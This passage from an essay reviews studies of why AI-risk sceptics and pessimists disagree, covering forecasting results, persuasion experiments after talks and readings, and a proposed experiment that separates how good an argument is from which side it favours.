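| Any of the broader set of harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 5 |
| Any of the broader set in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Changing the definition and deadline narrowed the gap far more than any crux was expected to. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The table suggests that definitions alone can make people look much further apart than they are.

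The two groups also expected the harm at different times. Pessimists expected nearly all of it before 2100. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the median sceptic put the chance of harm at 20% and the median pessimist put it at 1%. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median pessimist expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

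Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap to differences in worldview. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and that many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. Pessimists started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. Pessimists also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. People who differ in these ways could assess the same evidence honestly and still disagree widely about the risk.

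The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about such disagreements. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from identical assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. Disagreement persisted in the project, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Motivated reasoning would break the rationality condition, but people with different worldviews don't start from identical assumptions, so the theorem gives no reason to suspect motivated reasoning.

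The thousand-year forecasts count against the accusation that sceptics simply wanted to believe AI was harmless, because they gave a 30% chance of severe harm. But someone who wanted to feel personally safe might well put the danger two centuries away, and someone who wanted their own work to matter might put it within a few decades. Different worldviews would lead to forecasts like these, but these narrower motives could too.

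Participants' trust in their own side is similarly ambiguous. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median pessimist's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If superforecasters became much more worried, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected people they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, but people who wanted to keep agreeing with their friends would give the same answers.

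A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested a way to tell worldviews from motives. Pessimists who trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects have a general way of thinking, which may be mistaken, but those who trust such arguments only about AI may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. Similarly, if sceptics who demand real-world demonstrations of AI risk accept theoretical arguments about, for example, AI's benefits for economic growth, their caution about theory isn't a general worldview. The institute has proposed studying whether the difference between the two groups persists in other debates.

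### Hearing the case for AI risk

Other researchers have presented people with arguments about AI risk and measured the effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Kestin for about 35 more, and then took questions from the audience. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. It asked for the probability that AI would ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

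The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. This does not fit easily with the obvious explanation, that experts had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. If they had, and if such arguments tend to raise estimates permanently, people who knew them should have arrived more worried than newcomers. Perhaps the effect of the arguments wears off, or people who read more about AI also meet good counterarguments. The newcomers may also have been unusually worried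 to begin with, since they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of hearing a confident speaker or wanting to give the answer he hoped for. Only two of the ten experts changed their views, too few to show that experts as a group became less worried.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each one a short text to read. Three texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article, mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their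 agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and even Aschenbrenner's account and the *Wired* article had similar effects. The study could easily have missed a real difference, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If people's changes on the five-point scale typically vary by one point, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more, which is a lot to expect from a few minutes' reading.

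Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so the worry may have come first. The eleven sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also stayed sceptical after a median of 80 hours' work, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their views.

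### What being persuaded proves

Whether someone changes their mind after hearing an argument is not a reliable sign of how open-minded they are. A newcomer who becomes more worried after listening to Soares may have recognised good reasons, or may be easy to impress, in which case an equally skilled optimist could have reassured them the next evening. Newcomers at Harvard also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of genuine belief updating, but a persuasive speech with weak arguments could have produced both.

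People's willingness to change their views may also depend on who they think they are talking to. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that debate participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's position than those who thought it was human. This is only a correlation, and participants may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had just moved towards its position.

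A change of mind also does not show that the original belief was free of motives. Psychologists have often said that people believe conspiracy theories because they want to, yet *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that conversations with an AI that answered each person's own reasons lowered such beliefs substantially and durably. Perhaps motives mattered less than psychologists had thought, or perhaps, as Kunda argued, good enough evidence can overcome them. Either way, sceptics and pessimists who have ignored general arguments might still respond to answers to their particular doubts.

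Even scholars who agree to test their theories together often don't change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These projects were ordinary scientific disputes, so people evidently hold on to their theories even when the subject isn't existential risk.

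Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the sceptics' firmness showed. One argued that if a long, informal argument fails to convince careful people with good forecasting records and no obvious bias, its supporters should trust it less. A participant in the project replied that the organisers had chosen these sceptics for their disagreement, so their failure to be convinced is much weaker evidence than the same result from superforecasters chosen at random. Another participant, one of the two experts in the sceptical group, thought the result was still some evidence, because deeper study could have exposed holes in the sceptics' first estimates and didn't. This is fair, but it applies equally to the pessimists, who heard the sceptics' best objections and mostly kept their views.

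### Varying quality and direction separately

A better experiment would vary the quality of an argument independently of which side it favours. Researchers could write four versions of a short report on a new test of an AI model. Two would describe a sound method, with a large sample and a proper comparison. The other two would contain a deliberate flaw, such as a conclusion drawn from a few hand-picked cases. Within each pair, one report would have an alarming result and the other a reassuring one, with the same method, length and style. The reports would be new to every participant and would not name an author. Researchers would tell participants afterwards which results were invented.

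Each participant would privately give a p(doom) for a fixed outcome and deadline, read one randomly assigned version, and answer again. The table shows invented average shifts in log-odds towards the report's conclusion for four kinds of reader. A shift of 0.6 would take someone from 10% to about 17%.

| Kind of reader | Sound report, own side | Flawed report, own side | Sound report, other side | Flawed report, other side |
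|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Follows rhetoric | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Favours own side | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ignores every report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an experiment used only sound reports for the other side, a reader swayed by rhetoric would score nearly as high as one who follows the evidence. Adding flawed reports distinguishes the two readers. Comparing how readers respond to reports for each side then shows whether they are more critical of reports they dislike.

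Different starting beliefs could still produce some of that last pattern, because it is reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking everyone to look for flaws before giving a new estimate. They could also ask half the readers to consider how they would have judged the same method if it had produced the opposite result. This instruction removed bias in experiments Kunda described. If it made readers treat the two sides more equally, different starting beliefs would be a less likely explanation. That wouldn't prove self-deception, because the instruction also helps people who had made an honest mistake.

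If individual shifts typically vary by one unit of log-odds, researchers would need about 200 readers for each report to detect an average lean of 0.2 towards one's own side. That means 800 sceptics and 800 pessimists. Both camps could agree on the texts and the analysis beforehand. Rival researchers did this in Bowes and colleagues (2025), *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, which tested how political ideology relates to updating on evidence in 6,181 people. Finding 800 people in each camp with settled views on AI risk would be harder, since most of the public has probably never put a number on it.
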